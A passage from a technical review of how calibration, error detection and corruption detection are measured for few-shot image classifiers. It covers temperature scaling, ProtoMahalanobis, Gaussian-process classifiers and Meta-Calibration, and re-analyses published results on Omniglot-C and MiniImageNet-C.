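A perfect corruption detector is valuable in the first column but loses the user 50 points in the second. In both columns, it also misses the five errors on clean images. So a corrupted image that the classifier gets right shouldn't count as something to flag when the goal is to decide whether to accept an answer. Warning that the camera is dirty is useful to whoever maintains it, but that's a separate purpose.

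Rewarding corruption detection can work against robustness. If a classifier learns to ignore blur, its probabilities will be similar for sharp and blurred images, so they can't be used to detect the blur. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises this objection to detecting covariate shift from a model's predictions, and notes that a model that copes with mild shifts is preferable in many applications.

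### Detecting errors instead

The alternative is to treat wrong answers as the positive class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel define as a separate task from OOD detection. A corrupted query is then positive only if the classifier gets it wrong. Unseen-class queries can also be included as positives, since every answer to them is wrong.

The share of positives is a problem here too. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and it misclassified about 5% of the test images. The softmax score had an AUROC of 93%. Its AUPR was 100% with correct answers as positives, where chance is 95%, and 43% with errors as positives, where chance is 5%. *Average of Pruning* (2023) calls the version with errors as positives AUPR-Err, and this version is the informative one when errors are rare.

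In ordinary OOD detection, the researcher fixes the share of positives, but in error detection it depends on the classifier. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) reports AUPR with correct predictions as positives. On CIFAR-10, the paper's method, DAPPr, scored 99.2% and an older method, KL-PN, scored 35.2%. Their accuracies were 92.0% and 23.9%, which are also the AUPRs that random rankings would get, so most of the 64-point difference comes from accuracy. With errors as positives, the less accurate classifier would have had the higher baseline. AUROC removes this effect but doesn't show which classifier makes fewer errors, so accuracy has to be reported with it.

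### AUPR by severity

When researchers measure corruption detection, they should report each severity separately. Ni and colleagues do this for CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their classifiers are ordinary ones with plenty of training data, but the same issue arises in few-shot tests. DAPPr, R-EDL and F-EDL all train a network to estimate the uncertainty in its own class probabilities, while cross-entropy refers to standard training. Clean images are the positive class, and the last column is the average of the other five.

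| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 | 65.8 |
| R-EDL | 57.4 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 65.6 |
| F-EDL | 59.0 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 78.7 | 69.2 |
| DAPPr | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 | 69.6 |

DAPPr's AUPR rises by 21 points between severities 1 and 5, while the largest difference between any two of these methods at one severity is about 6 points. A paper that tested only severity 5 would seem to have a much better detector than one that tested only severity 1, even if both used the same model. The ranking also changes with severity. R-EDL scores higher than cross-entropy at severities 1 and 2 but lower from 3 to 5, which is not visible in their nearly equal averages. F-EDL leads DAPPr by only 0.2 points at severity 1, less than the variation between training runs.

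Pooling the severities into one ranking is also a problem because it changes the proportion of clean images. If each level has as many images as the clean set, clean images make up half of a test at one severity but only a sixth of a test that combines all five. The AUPR of a random ranking then drops from 0.50 to 0.17, or rises to 0.83 if corrupted images are the positive class. Averages that include severity 0 are also misleading, because both classes at that level are clean images. With equal shares, a detector that was perfect at severities 1 to 5 would average only 0.92 over the six levels.

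A low AUPR at severity 1 isn't necessarily a fault. If the classifier still gets 90% of those images right, the user in the example above does better to accept them all than to defer them all. At severity 5, with 60% accuracy, the same AUPR would mean that many wrong answers are hard to tell from right ones. AUPR at each severity is therefore most useful when read alongside accuracy at that severity.

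## Correcting confidence before methods are compared

Tuning each method's temperature on the same clean data removes the overconfidence that a single number can correct. Miscalibration that appears only under shift remains, and correcting it requires changing the classifier or its training.

### Temperature scaling step by step

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made it popular for neural networks. For a few-shot classifier it takes four steps:

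1. Draw episodes from the validation classes, with clean support sets and clean queries.
2. Run the finished classifier on them and save each query's logits and true class.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL over all the saved queries.
4. Keep this T fixed and divide the logits of every test query by it.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The order of a query's logits stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other correction that is linear in the logits leaves the predicted class unchanged. They also proved that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so the search in step 3 can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

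Suppose a two-class classifier gives every validation query a logit of 3 for the class it picks and 0 for the other. Its confidence is 0.95, but it is right only 80% of the time. According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the best temperature T makes the average logit of the true class equal to the average logit weighted by the model's probabilities. The true class has an average logit of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the weighted average is 3p, where p is the corrected confidence. Setting them equal gives p = 0.8, which requires T = 2.16. Real logits vary from query to query, so a single T can make these two quantities match only on average.

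The method fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the validation queries. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so minimizing it makes every prediction certain. This is a real risk on Omniglot, where the prototypical network of Willette and colleagues was right on 99.65% of clean 5-way 5-shot queries. If errors are independent, ten episodes of 75 queries have about a 7% chance of containing none, and if they contain only one or two, T depends heavily on those. Using hundreds of episodes is safer. Another option, which Mattei and Loureiro suggest for small validation sets, is to forbid temperatures below 1.

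A single temperature for all tasks is a compromise, since it may be too high for some and too low for others. *DATS* (2025), which studies classifiers that learn new classes over time, argues that a shared temperature ignores large differences in performance between tasks, but notes that a validation set for each task is impractical. It is also impractical for few-shot classifiers, because the only labels in a new task are those of the support set, which the classifier has already used. In a 1-shot episode, for example, each support image lies on its own prototype, so a prototypical network would classify all of them correctly and the fitted temperature would be zero.

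### Scores before and after

Correcting the temperature can reverse a ranking by ECE as well as one by NLL. Bohdal and colleagues compared ordinary training with their own method, Meta-Calibration, which adjusts the training settings to lower the calibration error. These are the results for a ResNet-110 network on CIFAR-100:

| Training | ECE before | Fitted T | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.19% | 2.03 | 3.37% |
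| Meta-Calibration | 4.78% | 1.03 | 4.18% |

Meta-Calibration leads by 12 points before temperature scaling but falls slightly behind after it. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports results before and after temperature scaling for every method it tests. With a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images, its method beats ordinary training by 3.5 points before temperature scaling (0.65% against 4.16%) and by less than half a point after it (0.68% against 1.14%).

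It's also worth checking that the temperature fit has finished. Willette and colleagues fitted the temperatures of their baselines with 50 iterations of L-BFGS at a learning rate of 0.001. Each L-BFGS step is normally sized to reach the minimum. If the program multiplied every step by 0.001, 50 steps would have covered only about 5% of the distance. That may be why Reptile still had an ECE of 8.73% on clean 20-way 1-shot Omniglot episodes, which is high for a classifier after temperature scaling. A result from Mattei and Loureiro gives a simple check, because at the best T the NLL on the validation queries equals the average entropy of the corrected probabilities, which is the NLL expected if those probabilities were true.

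### Why a temperature fitted on clean episodes fails on corrupted ones

A temperature is right only while logits and accuracy are related as they were in validation, and corruption changes that relation. Suppose that, in the two-class example, corruption lowers accuracy faster than it narrows the gap between the logits:

| Queries | Accuracy | Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2.16 | T that would be right |
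|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.16 |
| Mild corruption | 70% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.95 |
| Severe corruption | 55% | 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 9.97 |

Under severe corruption, the clean temperature still cuts overconfidence from 0.33 to 0.17, but removing all of it would take a temperature more than four times as high. A compromise of T = 5 would leave the classifier underconfident on clean queries, where confidence would be 0.65 and accuracy is 0.80, and still overconfident on severely corrupted ones, where confidence would be 0.60 and accuracy is 0.55.

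Experiments with ordinary image classifiers show much the same pattern. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that temperature scaling improved on the uncorrected model in many cases on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, but did much worse under severe corruption, especially noise. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), corrections fitted after training worked well at severities 1 and 2 but less well at higher severities. Under severe shift, some left the model worse calibrated than it was without correction.

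If a classifier is calibrated on clean data, the fitted temperature is close to 1 and has little effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on 16 image encoders for satellite and aerial photographs, with 400 images per dataset set aside for calibration. On two of the datasets, the average ECE was about 2% on clean images. Under simulated cloud of severity 3, it rose to 44% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 25% for general-purpose ones. Across the study, temperature scaling did not counteract the loss of calibration under shift. On Omniglot, the prototypical network of Willette and colleagues had an ECE of 0.09% on clean 5-way 5-shot queries, which left almost nothing for a temperature fitted on clean data to correct, but its ECE on corrupted queries was about 41%.

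A correction fitted on one dataset can shift confidence in the wrong direction on another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes two networks that detect a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Both were underconfident on validation images from the dataset they were trained on, so the fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On another hospital's X-rays, these temperatures had a mixed effect on ECE but consistently raised confidence in wrong answers. ECE alone would not have shown this, so average confidence on errors is worth reporting too.

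### Confidence far from the prototypes

As the first section showed, a prototypical network can become more confident as a query moves away from both prototypes. The distances explain why. Suppose two prototypes μ₁ and μ₂ are a distance d apart, and a query lies at z = μ₁ + c(μ₂ − μ₁). At c = 1 the query is on the second prototype. At larger c it is beyond μ₂ on the same line, at a distance cd from μ₁ and (c − 1)d from μ₂.

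If each logit is minus the plain distance, the gap between the logits is

cd − (c − 1)d = d

The position c cancels out, so the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d)) however far away the query is. If each logit is minus the squared distance, which is the usual choice, the gap is

c²d² − (c − 1)²d² = (2c − 1)d²

This gap grows without limit as c increases, so confidence rises towards 1. For prototypes at a distance of 1, the two versions compare like this:

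| Query position c | Confidence, plain distance | Confidence, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

For a query off the line, the triangle inequality keeps the gap between plain distances from exceeding d. The gap between squared distances has no limit, and it stays constant only when the query moves at right angles to the line. Temperature scaling only moves the problem to more distant queries, because an unbounded gap divided by T is still unbounded. At T = 10, the query at c = 10 gets a confidence of 0.87, but one at c = 50 again gets 1.00.

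Willette and colleagues state the constant-confidence result in their equation 3, but the classifier they define just before it uses squared distance, so overconfidence far from the data is worse than their formula implies.

### Noise that grows with distance

The proposed remedy, ProtoMahalanobis, is a prototypical network that also learns a shape for each class and adds noise to the logits of queries that are far from every class.

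An ordinary prototypical network treats each class as a round cloud of the same size. A covariance matrix Σ describes a more realistic cloud, which may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. The support set is too small to estimate this matrix directly, since five images vary in at most four directions around their mean, and the miniImageNet features have 1,600 dimensions. ProtoMahalanobis instead uses a second network to predict it. This network takes the support features of one class, minus their mean, and outputs a diagonal matrix Λ and a thin matrix Φ, which combine into Σ = Λ + ΦΦᵀ. Because it trains on many episodes, it can learn which spreads are typical and apply that knowledge to a new class. (With only one example, subtracting the mean would leave nothing, so the method skips that step.)

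The logit for class c is then

m_c = −½D_c² − ½ ln|Σ_c|, with D_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

D_c is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to an offset in directions where the class varies a lot. An offset of 2 adds 1 to D_c² along a direction with variance 4, but 16 along a direction with variance 0.25.

The energy of the query sets the amount of noise:

v = max(ε, −(1/T) ln Σ_c exp(−D_c²))

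The sum runs over the classes, and ε is a small positive constant. Far from the data, v is roughly the squared distance to the nearest class divided by T. The method draws a set of logits from normal distributions with means m_c and variance v, applies the softmax, repeats this many times and averages the probabilities. When the noise is much larger than the gaps between the logits, the most probable class varies between draws, so the averaged probabilities are nearly uniform. Each logit needs its own noise, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax.

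For example, take prototypes at (0, 0) and (1, 0) in a plane, with Σ equal to the identity matrix for both classes and T = 1:

| Query | Confidence without noise | Confidence averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| (2, 0) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| (10, 0) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| (2, 10) | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Near the prototypes the noise is negligible. At (2, 10) it brings the confidence almost down to 0.5, the minimum for two classes. But along the line through the prototypes, the logit gap and the typical size of the noise both grow in proportion to distance, so confidence levels off at about 0.76 instead of rising towards 1. Features with hundreds of dimensions have many more directions nearly perpendicular to this line, so a shift in an arbitrary direction would look more like the last row.

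This depends on distance being informative. If the feature network maps a damaged image to the same place as a familiar class, the energy is low and the method adds no noise. Willette and colleagues therefore constrain the network's layers so that they can't stretch or shrink distances too much.

The noise scale T needs tuning after training. Tuning starts at T = 1 and adds 1 until the NLL of the averaged predictions is no higher than the NLL without noise. Unlike an ordinary temperature, a higher T means less noise and more confidence. The rule therefore selects the whole-number T that gives the most noise without making the NLL worse.

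The result therefore depends on the tuning data, which Willette and colleagues don't name. With clean queries, T rises until the noise does little harm. With badly corrupted queries, the search would probably stop at T = 1, because the noise improves an overconfident classifier's NLL on those queries. The rule also limits the harm to NLL rather than ECE. On clean 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet queries, the diagonal version of the method had an ECE of 8.3%, compared with 4.1% for the prototypical network, but under corruption its ECE was much lower than the network's.

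The sampling step doesn't need a learned covariance, so one could also add it to a plain prototypical network. The benchmark tables don't include that combination, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the covariance and how much from the noise.

### Averaging over functions

Snell and Zemel get a similar effect from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Their classifier has one unknown function per class, which maps any image to its logit for that class. Before the classifier uses the support set, every logit has mean zero, and similar images tend to have similar logits. The support labels make some functions more probable than others. For a query, the classifier averages its predicted probabilities over the functions, weighted by how probable they are given the support labels.

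When a query resembles the support images, its logits vary little between plausible functions, so the classifier can be confident. If the query resembles none of them, the support labels provide little information about its logits. The logits stay spread around zero for every class, and averaging the predicted probabilities over the plausible functions gives a nearly uniform distribution.

The kernel measures the similarity between two images as the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, multiplied by a learned scale. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so moving a query further from the origin in the same direction doesn't change the classifier's confidence, unlike in a prototypical network with squared distances.

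The softmax makes exact averaging impossible. Snell and Zemel replace it with a product of two-class comparisons between the true class and each of the others, and they add auxiliary random variables so that each step of the calculation uses normal distributions. The computation grows with the cube of the number of support images, which is manageable in a few-shot task. They acknowledge that treating the comparisons as independent can make the distribution over functions too narrow, and so make the classifier overconfident. Their benchmark scores nevertheless show good calibration.

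The feature network and the kernel scale are learned from ordinary training episodes. Training maximises either the probability of all the labels in an episode or the probability of the query labels given the support set. Neither objective needs separate calibration data.

Averaging over functions can also make a classifier too cautious on clean data. Lehmann and colleagues put a Gaussian process on top of their frozen satellite encoders, which roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Results from the cloudy images alone would not have shown this increase.

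### Training for calibration

Meta-Calibration changes how the classifier trains. Its main setting is label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.05, the target for the true class is 0.955 instead of 1. More smoothing makes a model less confident. Bohdal and colleagues learn the amount of smoothing, using either one value for all classes or one per class.

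Training alternates between taking a gradient step on training images with smoothed labels and adjusting the smoothing to reduce calibration error on separate images. The soft bins described earlier don't make ECE fully differentiable, because accuracy also jumps from 0 to 1 when the true class becomes the top-ranked class. Bohdal and colleagues therefore replace this jump with a smooth estimate of the true class's rank.

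For distribution shift, Meta-Calibration keeps the training images clean but corrupts the images used to set the smoothing. The 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at five severities give 95 domains. The test uses 22 of them, including impulse noise, motion blur, fog and elastic distortion at every severity, and the other 73 are available for setting the smoothing. With one smoothing value per class, the average ECE on the test domains fell from 13.8% to 9.4%, and the ECE in the worst domain fell from 58.9% to 40.5%. The method was tested on ordinary classifiers with thousands of images per class, so these figures don't show how well it would work with five images per class.

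*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* saves a copy of the model from early in training, when calibration is better, and penalises the final model if its predictions move too far from the copy's. A validation set determines when to save the copy.

In *Calibration of Few-Shot Classification Tasks*, Kim and Yun (2022) present task calibration, a method designed for few-shot learning. Meta-training usually treats all episodes alike, even though the support set is sometimes a poor guide to the queries. For instance, the support images of a dog breed might all show puppies while the queries show adults. Ordinary training still pushes the model to be confident in the right answer, even though the support set doesn't justify it. Task calibration measures the mismatch between support set and queries during meta-training and uses it to keep the model from becoming indiscriminately confident. It works with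 both MAML and prototypical networks, and Kim and Yun report better calibration without a loss of accuracy, including under dataset shift. Their code includes a test in which a model trained on miniImageNet classifies birds.

### What validation data each method needs

These corrections use different amounts of information about the test conditions:

| Correction | Data for calibration | Can it change the predicted class? |
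|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled validation episodes | No |
| ProtoMahalanobis | Labelled data to set the noise scale (source not named) | Yes, through the learned covariance |
| Gaussian process | None beyond the training episodes | Yes |
| Meta-Calibration | Separate labelled images, clean or corrupted | Yes |
| Task calibration | None beyond the training episodes | Yes |

Bohdal and colleagues ran a check that shows how much this matters. In their main experiment, only Meta-Calibration had access to corrupted images. A variant of focal loss, a training objective that puts less weight on easy examples, had an average ECE of 11.3% on the 22 test domains. That was better than Meta-Calibration without corrupted images (13.8%) and worse than Meta-Calibration with them (9.4%). They then let every method train on the corrupted images:

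| Method | Average ECE | ECE in the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Calibration, one value per class | 2.76% | 10.72% |
| Fixed label smoothing | 3.13% | 10.35% |
| Focal loss | 4.02% | 5.81% |
| Focal loss variant | 4.13% | 9.86% |

Meta-Calibration still had the lowest average, but it was only 0.4 points below fixed label smoothing, and its worst-domain result was the worst of the four. Access to corrupted training images made far more difference than the choice of method. It improved the focal loss variant by about 7 points, whereas the largest difference between any two averages in this table is 1.4 points.

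The rule that every method should use the same validation data therefore also applies to these corrections. If one method tunes its noise scale on corrupted queries, the baselines should fit their temperatures on those queries too. Methods that need no calibration data, such as the Gaussian process, should also get a fitted temperature, because otherwise they alone would lack a correction that any user could apply.

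## Results on corrupted images

The most detailed scores for few-shot classifiers on corrupted images come from the evaluation of ProtoMahalanobis, the noise-adding method from the last section. Willette and colleagues compared it with six baselines on Omniglot-C and MiniImageNet-C. Two of the baselines, MAML and Reptile, adapt by gradient descent. The other four are the prototypical network and three variants of it: Protonet-SN, which limits how far its layers can stretch distances, and ProtoDDU and ProtoSNGP, which estimate the spread of the features.

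All the networks have only four convolutional layers. The prototype-based ones have shortcut connections, and MAML has half as many filters as Reptile on miniImageNet, so the architecture may explain part of any difference between the two families. The support images are clean, and the query images are corrupted in 17 different ways. All the baselines have a fitted temperature.

The published scores are averages over severities 0 to 5, where 0 means clean images. In a separate experiment, the paper also reports scores at each severity for one version of ProtoMahalanobis. Their unweighted averages are 59.6% accuracy and 6.4% ECE, close to the 59.9% and 6.1% in the main table. The six levels therefore seem to have equal weight, so the formula from the section on building the test can remove the clean images from the averages. The ECEs also appear to be pooled over episodes, because the prototypical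 network's ECE on clean Omniglot is 0.09%, and chance alone would keep an average of per-episode ECEs near 0.5%.

### Better calibration without better detection

These scores are for 5-way 5-shot Omniglot-C and include severity 0. The ProtoMahalanobis scores are for its diagonal version, which learns a separate spread for each feature but no correlations between features.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUPR |
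|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 65.0% | 28.1% | 3.66 | 0.602 |
| Reptile | 61.3% | 24.9% | 2.30 | 0.617 |
| Prototypical network | 60.9% | 34.1% | 6.53 | 0.867 |
| Protonet-SN | 60.1% | 35.1% | 7.19 | 0.869 |
| ProtoDDU | 60.3% | 27.8% | 10.95 | 0.675 |
| ProtoSNGP | 59.2% | 29.3% | 2.53 | 0.875 |
| ProtoMahalanobis | 60.8% | 5.9% | 1.01 | 0.869 |

ProtoMahalanobis is about as accurate as the prototypical network, but its ECE is less than a fifth as high. With the clean images excluded, the prototypical network is right on 53% of queries and has an ECE of 41%. If all of that calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence is 94%. Most of its answers would then pass the 0.8 threshold from the first section, and a user who accepted every answer would lose about 1.3 points per query.

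The NLLs differ even more. On corrupted queries alone, the prototypical network has an NLL of 7.83 and ProtoMahalanobis has an NLL of 1.21, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.30 for the true class.

Yet the two methods have almost the same AUPR. Willette and colleagues don't state which queries count as out-of-distribution in this test, but the scores are consistent with comparing corrupted queries to an equal number of clean ones. AUPR would then be about 0.5 at severity 0, and the other five levels would need to average about 0.94 to give the overall 0.867. These values also reproduce the spread across severities in the published table.

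The AUPRs are so similar because ProtoMahalanobis adds noise to the logits only after computing their energy, which is the detection score. The energy also determines the amount of noise, which changes the probabilities but does not affect the ranking. The learned covariance does change the energy, but it hardly improves the ranking.

This means the plain prototypical network's logits already contained most of the information needed to recognise a corrupted character, and the softmax discarded it. Someone who already uses a prototypical network could set a threshold on its energy and detect corrupted characters about as well as with ProtoMahalanobis. The new method is useful to someone who needs the probabilities themselves.

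A classifier can also be better calibrated but worse at detecting corrupted images. Reptile has a lower ECE than the prototypical network (24.9% against 34.1%) but a much lower AUPR (0.617 against 0.867). In 20-way 5-shot episodes, MAML's AUPR is 0.440. If half the queries are corrupted, this is worse than random, so MAML's energy score tends to rank corrupted characters as more familiar than clean ones.

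### How the scores change with severity

The severity scores are for the rank-1 version of ProtoMahalanobis, which adds one learned direction of correlation between features. They come from 5-way 5-shot Omniglot episodes.

| Severity | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.6% | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 63.4% | 5.2% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 56.3% | 6.9% | 1.14 |
| 3 | 52.5% | 6.6% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 45.1% | 8.3% | 1.37 |
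| 5 | 40.7% | 10.3% | 1.46 |

The mildest corruption, severity 1, lowers accuracy by 36 points, and going from severity 1 to severity 5 lowers it by only 23 more. Because Omniglot-C's severities were set for large photographs, few of its images are only slightly damaged, so how a classifier behaves under slight damage is mostly unknown.

Confidence tracks accuracy fairly well as accuracy falls. Even at severity 5, the ECE is only 10%, and the NLL is still below 1.61, the score of a uniform guess.

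In the same experiment, Willette and colleagues tested whether the learned covariance matters. They made altered versions of the inverse covariance matrix that the model predicts, each with a different eigenvalue reset to 1, which overwrites the learned spread in one direction of feature space. The original matrix had better accuracy, NLL and ECE than every altered one at every severity. At severity 5, the altered matrices had an average ECE of 17.3%, compared with 10.3% for the original.

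So the covariance isn't arbitrary, at least for a network trained to work with it. But adding directions of correlation to ProtoMahalanobis didn't help. On 5-way 5-shot Omniglot-C, the four versions with one to eight directions had ECEs between 6.1% and 7.1%, all slightly worse than the diagonal version's 5.9%.

### Worse than a uniform guess

MiniImageNet-C is harder because the classifiers make many mistakes even on clean photographs. These are the 5-shot scores, again including severity 0.

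| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 39.3% | 24.0% | 1.748 | 0.628 |
| Reptile | 39.2% | 17.6% | 1.581 | 0.749 |
| Prototypical network | 41.4% | 27.8% | 2.123 | 0.579 |
| Protonet-SN | 41.0% | 28.0% | 2.112 | 0.572 |
| ProtoDDU | 41.5% | 27.1% | 2.180 | 0.620 |
| ProtoSNGP | 41.2% | 26.0% | 1.889 | 0.653 |
| ProtoMahalanobis | 40.7% | 15.6% | 1.630 | 0.578 |

Reptile is the only method in the table with a better NLL than the 1.609 of a uniform guess, and the only baseline that beats it in the 1-shot test. ProtoMahalanobis is slightly worse than a uniform guess with five shots and slightly better with one (1.556).

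These averages still include clean images, which improve every method's scores. The next table excludes clean images. Its third column gives the lowest NLL among the six baselines.

| Test, corrupted queries only | Uniform guess | Best baseline | ProtoMahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot-C, 5-way 5-shot | 1.61 | 2.75 (Reptile) | 1.21 |
| Omniglot-C, 5-way 1-shot | 1.61 | 1.81 (MAML) | 1.43 |
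| Omniglot-C, 20-way 5-shot | 3.00 | 4.70 (Reptile) | 2.95 |
| Omniglot-C, 20-way 1-shot | 3.00 | 3.36 (Reptile) | 4.61 |
| MiniImageNet-C, 1-shot | 1.61 | 1.64 (Reptile) | 1.61 |
| MiniImageNet-C, 5-shot | 1.61 | 1.70 (Reptile) | 1.78 |

On average over the five corruption levels, no baseline beats a uniform guess in any of the six tests, even after temperature scaling. ProtoMahalanobis beats it clearly in two tests and narrowly in a third. In the 1-shot photograph test it falls just short, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.612 against 1.609 for the uniform guess.

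The classifiers' answers still carry some information about the class. In the 5-shot photograph test, the prototypical network is right on 36% of corrupted queries, well above the 20% expected by chance. If it always gave its chosen class a probability of 36% and split the rest evenly among the other classes, its NLL would fall from 2.38 to 1.54, lower than that of either Reptile or ProtoMahalanobis. Choosing 36% would require labelled corrupted images, but the comparison shows that these scores exceed 1.61, the NLL of a uniform prediction, because of bad probabilities rather than a lack of information about the class.

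### When the measures pick different winners

In the 5-shot MiniImageNet-C test, ProtoDDU has the highest accuracy, ProtoMahalanobis has the lowest ECE, and Reptile has the best NLL and AUPR.

On corrupted images, ProtoMahalanobis has a better ECE than Reptile but a worse NLL. This disagreement is the more surprising one because ProtoMahalanobis is also more accurate. NLL also depends on how much probability a classifier leaves for the true class when its prediction is wrong, and a few queries with almost none can outweigh a small advantage elsewhere. ProtoMahalanobis probably has more such queries, though confirming this would require the individual predictions. Its NLL is worse only under corruption; on clean photographs it is better than Reptile's (0.887 against 0.967).

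Reptile detects corrupted photographs better than the prototypical network, with an AUPR of 0.749 against 0.579. On characters, the prototypical network does better, with 0.867 against 0.617. Distance in feature space seems to be a good sign of corruption in simple drawings but a poor one in photographs, at least with networks this small.

ProtoMahalanobis doesn't always have the lowest ECE. In 20-way 1-shot Omniglot-C episodes, Reptile's ECE is 20.0% and the diagonal ProtoMahalanobis model's is 22.0%. Reptile has the highest ECE on clean images in that setting, 8.7%, which may be related to its lower ECE on corrupted images.

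### Why underconfidence looks like good calibration

Suppose one classifier is perfectly calibrated on clean images and another is 12 points underconfident. Corruption lowers the accuracy of both from 70% to 50%, but it lowers their confidence by only 4 points.

| Queries | Accuracy | Calibrated model: confidence | Gap | Underconfident model: confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 70% | 0 | 58% | 12 |
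| Corrupted | 50% | 66% | 16 | 54% | 4 |

The second classifier has a quarter of the first one's calibration error on corrupted queries, but it didn't respond to the corruption any better. Its confidence was too low to begin with, so the drop in accuracy narrowed the gap between the two. If all five corrupted levels looked like this, the average calibration error over six levels would be 13.3 for the calibrated classifier and 5.3 for the underconfident one. A benchmark with five corrupted levels and one clean level therefore favours underconfidence. Similarly, *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) interprets ECE together with accuracy and proper scores because a classifier with low confidence and low accuracy can have a small ECE.

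Willette and colleagues saw the same effect in two other methods. Reptile was the best calibrated baseline under corruption, but it could be underconfident on clean characters. In 5-way 1-shot Omniglot episodes, Deep Kernel Transfer, a few-shot classifier based on Gaussian processes, was well calibrated on corrupted images but underconfident on clean ones.

Whether this also explains the results for ProtoMahalanobis depends on how far its confidence falls when the images are corrupted. The paper doesn't give average confidences, but average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. On clean 5-way 5-shot Omniglot episodes, ProtoMahalanobis has an accuracy of 99.6% and an ECE of 1.1%, so its average confidence is at least 98.5%. On corrupted queries, its accuracy is 53.0% and its ECE is 6.8%, so its average confidence is at most 59.8%. Its average confidence therefore falls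 by more than 38 points.

The table gives this minimum for all six tests, next to the fall in ProtoMahalanobis's accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

| Test | Fall in accuracy | Minimum fall in confidence, prototypical network | Minimum fall in confidence, ProtoMahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot-C, 5-way 5-shot | 47 | 6 | 39 |
| Omniglot-C, 5-way 1-shot | 49 | 5 | 34 |
| Omniglot-C, 20-way 5-shot | 64 | 11 | 51 |
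| Omniglot-C, 20-way 1-shot | 65 | 13 | 38 |
| MiniImageNet-C, 1-shot | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| MiniImageNet-C, 5-shot | 31 | 0 | 5 |

The Omniglot results matter to a user because the confidence of ProtoMahalanobis is high on clean characters and drops sharply on damaged ones. Its ECE on clean characters is never above 2.1%, so underconfidence there can explain only a small part of its leads of 26 to 41 points.

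However, a plain prototypical network with a higher temperature might do the same. Suppose the largest logit leads the other four by 20 on a clean character and by 5 on a damaged one. The confidences are 100% and 97% at a temperature of 1, and 99% and 52% at a temperature of 3.4. The higher temperature lowers confidence by one point on the clean character and by 45 points on the damaged one, because clean characters are so easy that their confidence stays near 100% at either temperature. ProtoMahalanobis loses about as much confidence on clean characters. A fair test, which the published comparison doesn't include, would raise the prototypical network's temperature until its clean ECE matched that of ProtoMahalanobis, and then compare the two on corrupted queries.

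The 1-shot result on photographs is much weaker. ProtoMahalanobis appears better calibrated on corrupted photographs (ECE 7.9%) than on clean ones (9.4%), but these ECEs are no evidence that it recognises damage. A classifier that gave the same answers with a confidence of 38.5% on every photograph would have nearly the same ECEs, 8.3% and 9.8%, if its accuracy were below 38.5% at every corruption level.

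ProtoMahalanobis and the constant classifier differ in NLL. If the constant classifier split the remaining probability evenly, its NLL on clean photographs would be 1.43, clearly worse than the 1.28 of ProtoMahalanobis. On corrupted photographs it would be 1.60, slightly better than 1.61. The probabilities of ProtoMahalanobis are therefore more informative than a constant on clean photographs but not on corrupted ones.

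The 5-shot test lies in between. On corrupted photographs, ProtoMahalanobis has an ECE of 17.0%, which is 15.5 points lower than the prototypical network's 32.5%. If the prototypical network's average confidence is about right on clean photographs, as temperature scaling should ensure, ProtoMahalanobis starts at most 10 points lower. This underconfidence could explain up to about two thirds of the difference in ECE, and the rest would have to come from a larger fall in ProtoMahalanobis's confidence on corrupted photographs.

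### The price on clean images

On clean miniImageNet photographs, ProtoMahalanobis is worse than the prototypical network on every measure except AUPR, which here measures detection of unseen classes. Someone whose images are mostly clean would therefore get worse results on most of them in exchange for this protection.

| Clean miniImageNet | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, 1-shot | 48.6% | 5.6% | 1.245 |
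| ProtoMahalanobis, 1-shot | 48.3% | 9.4% | 1.277 |
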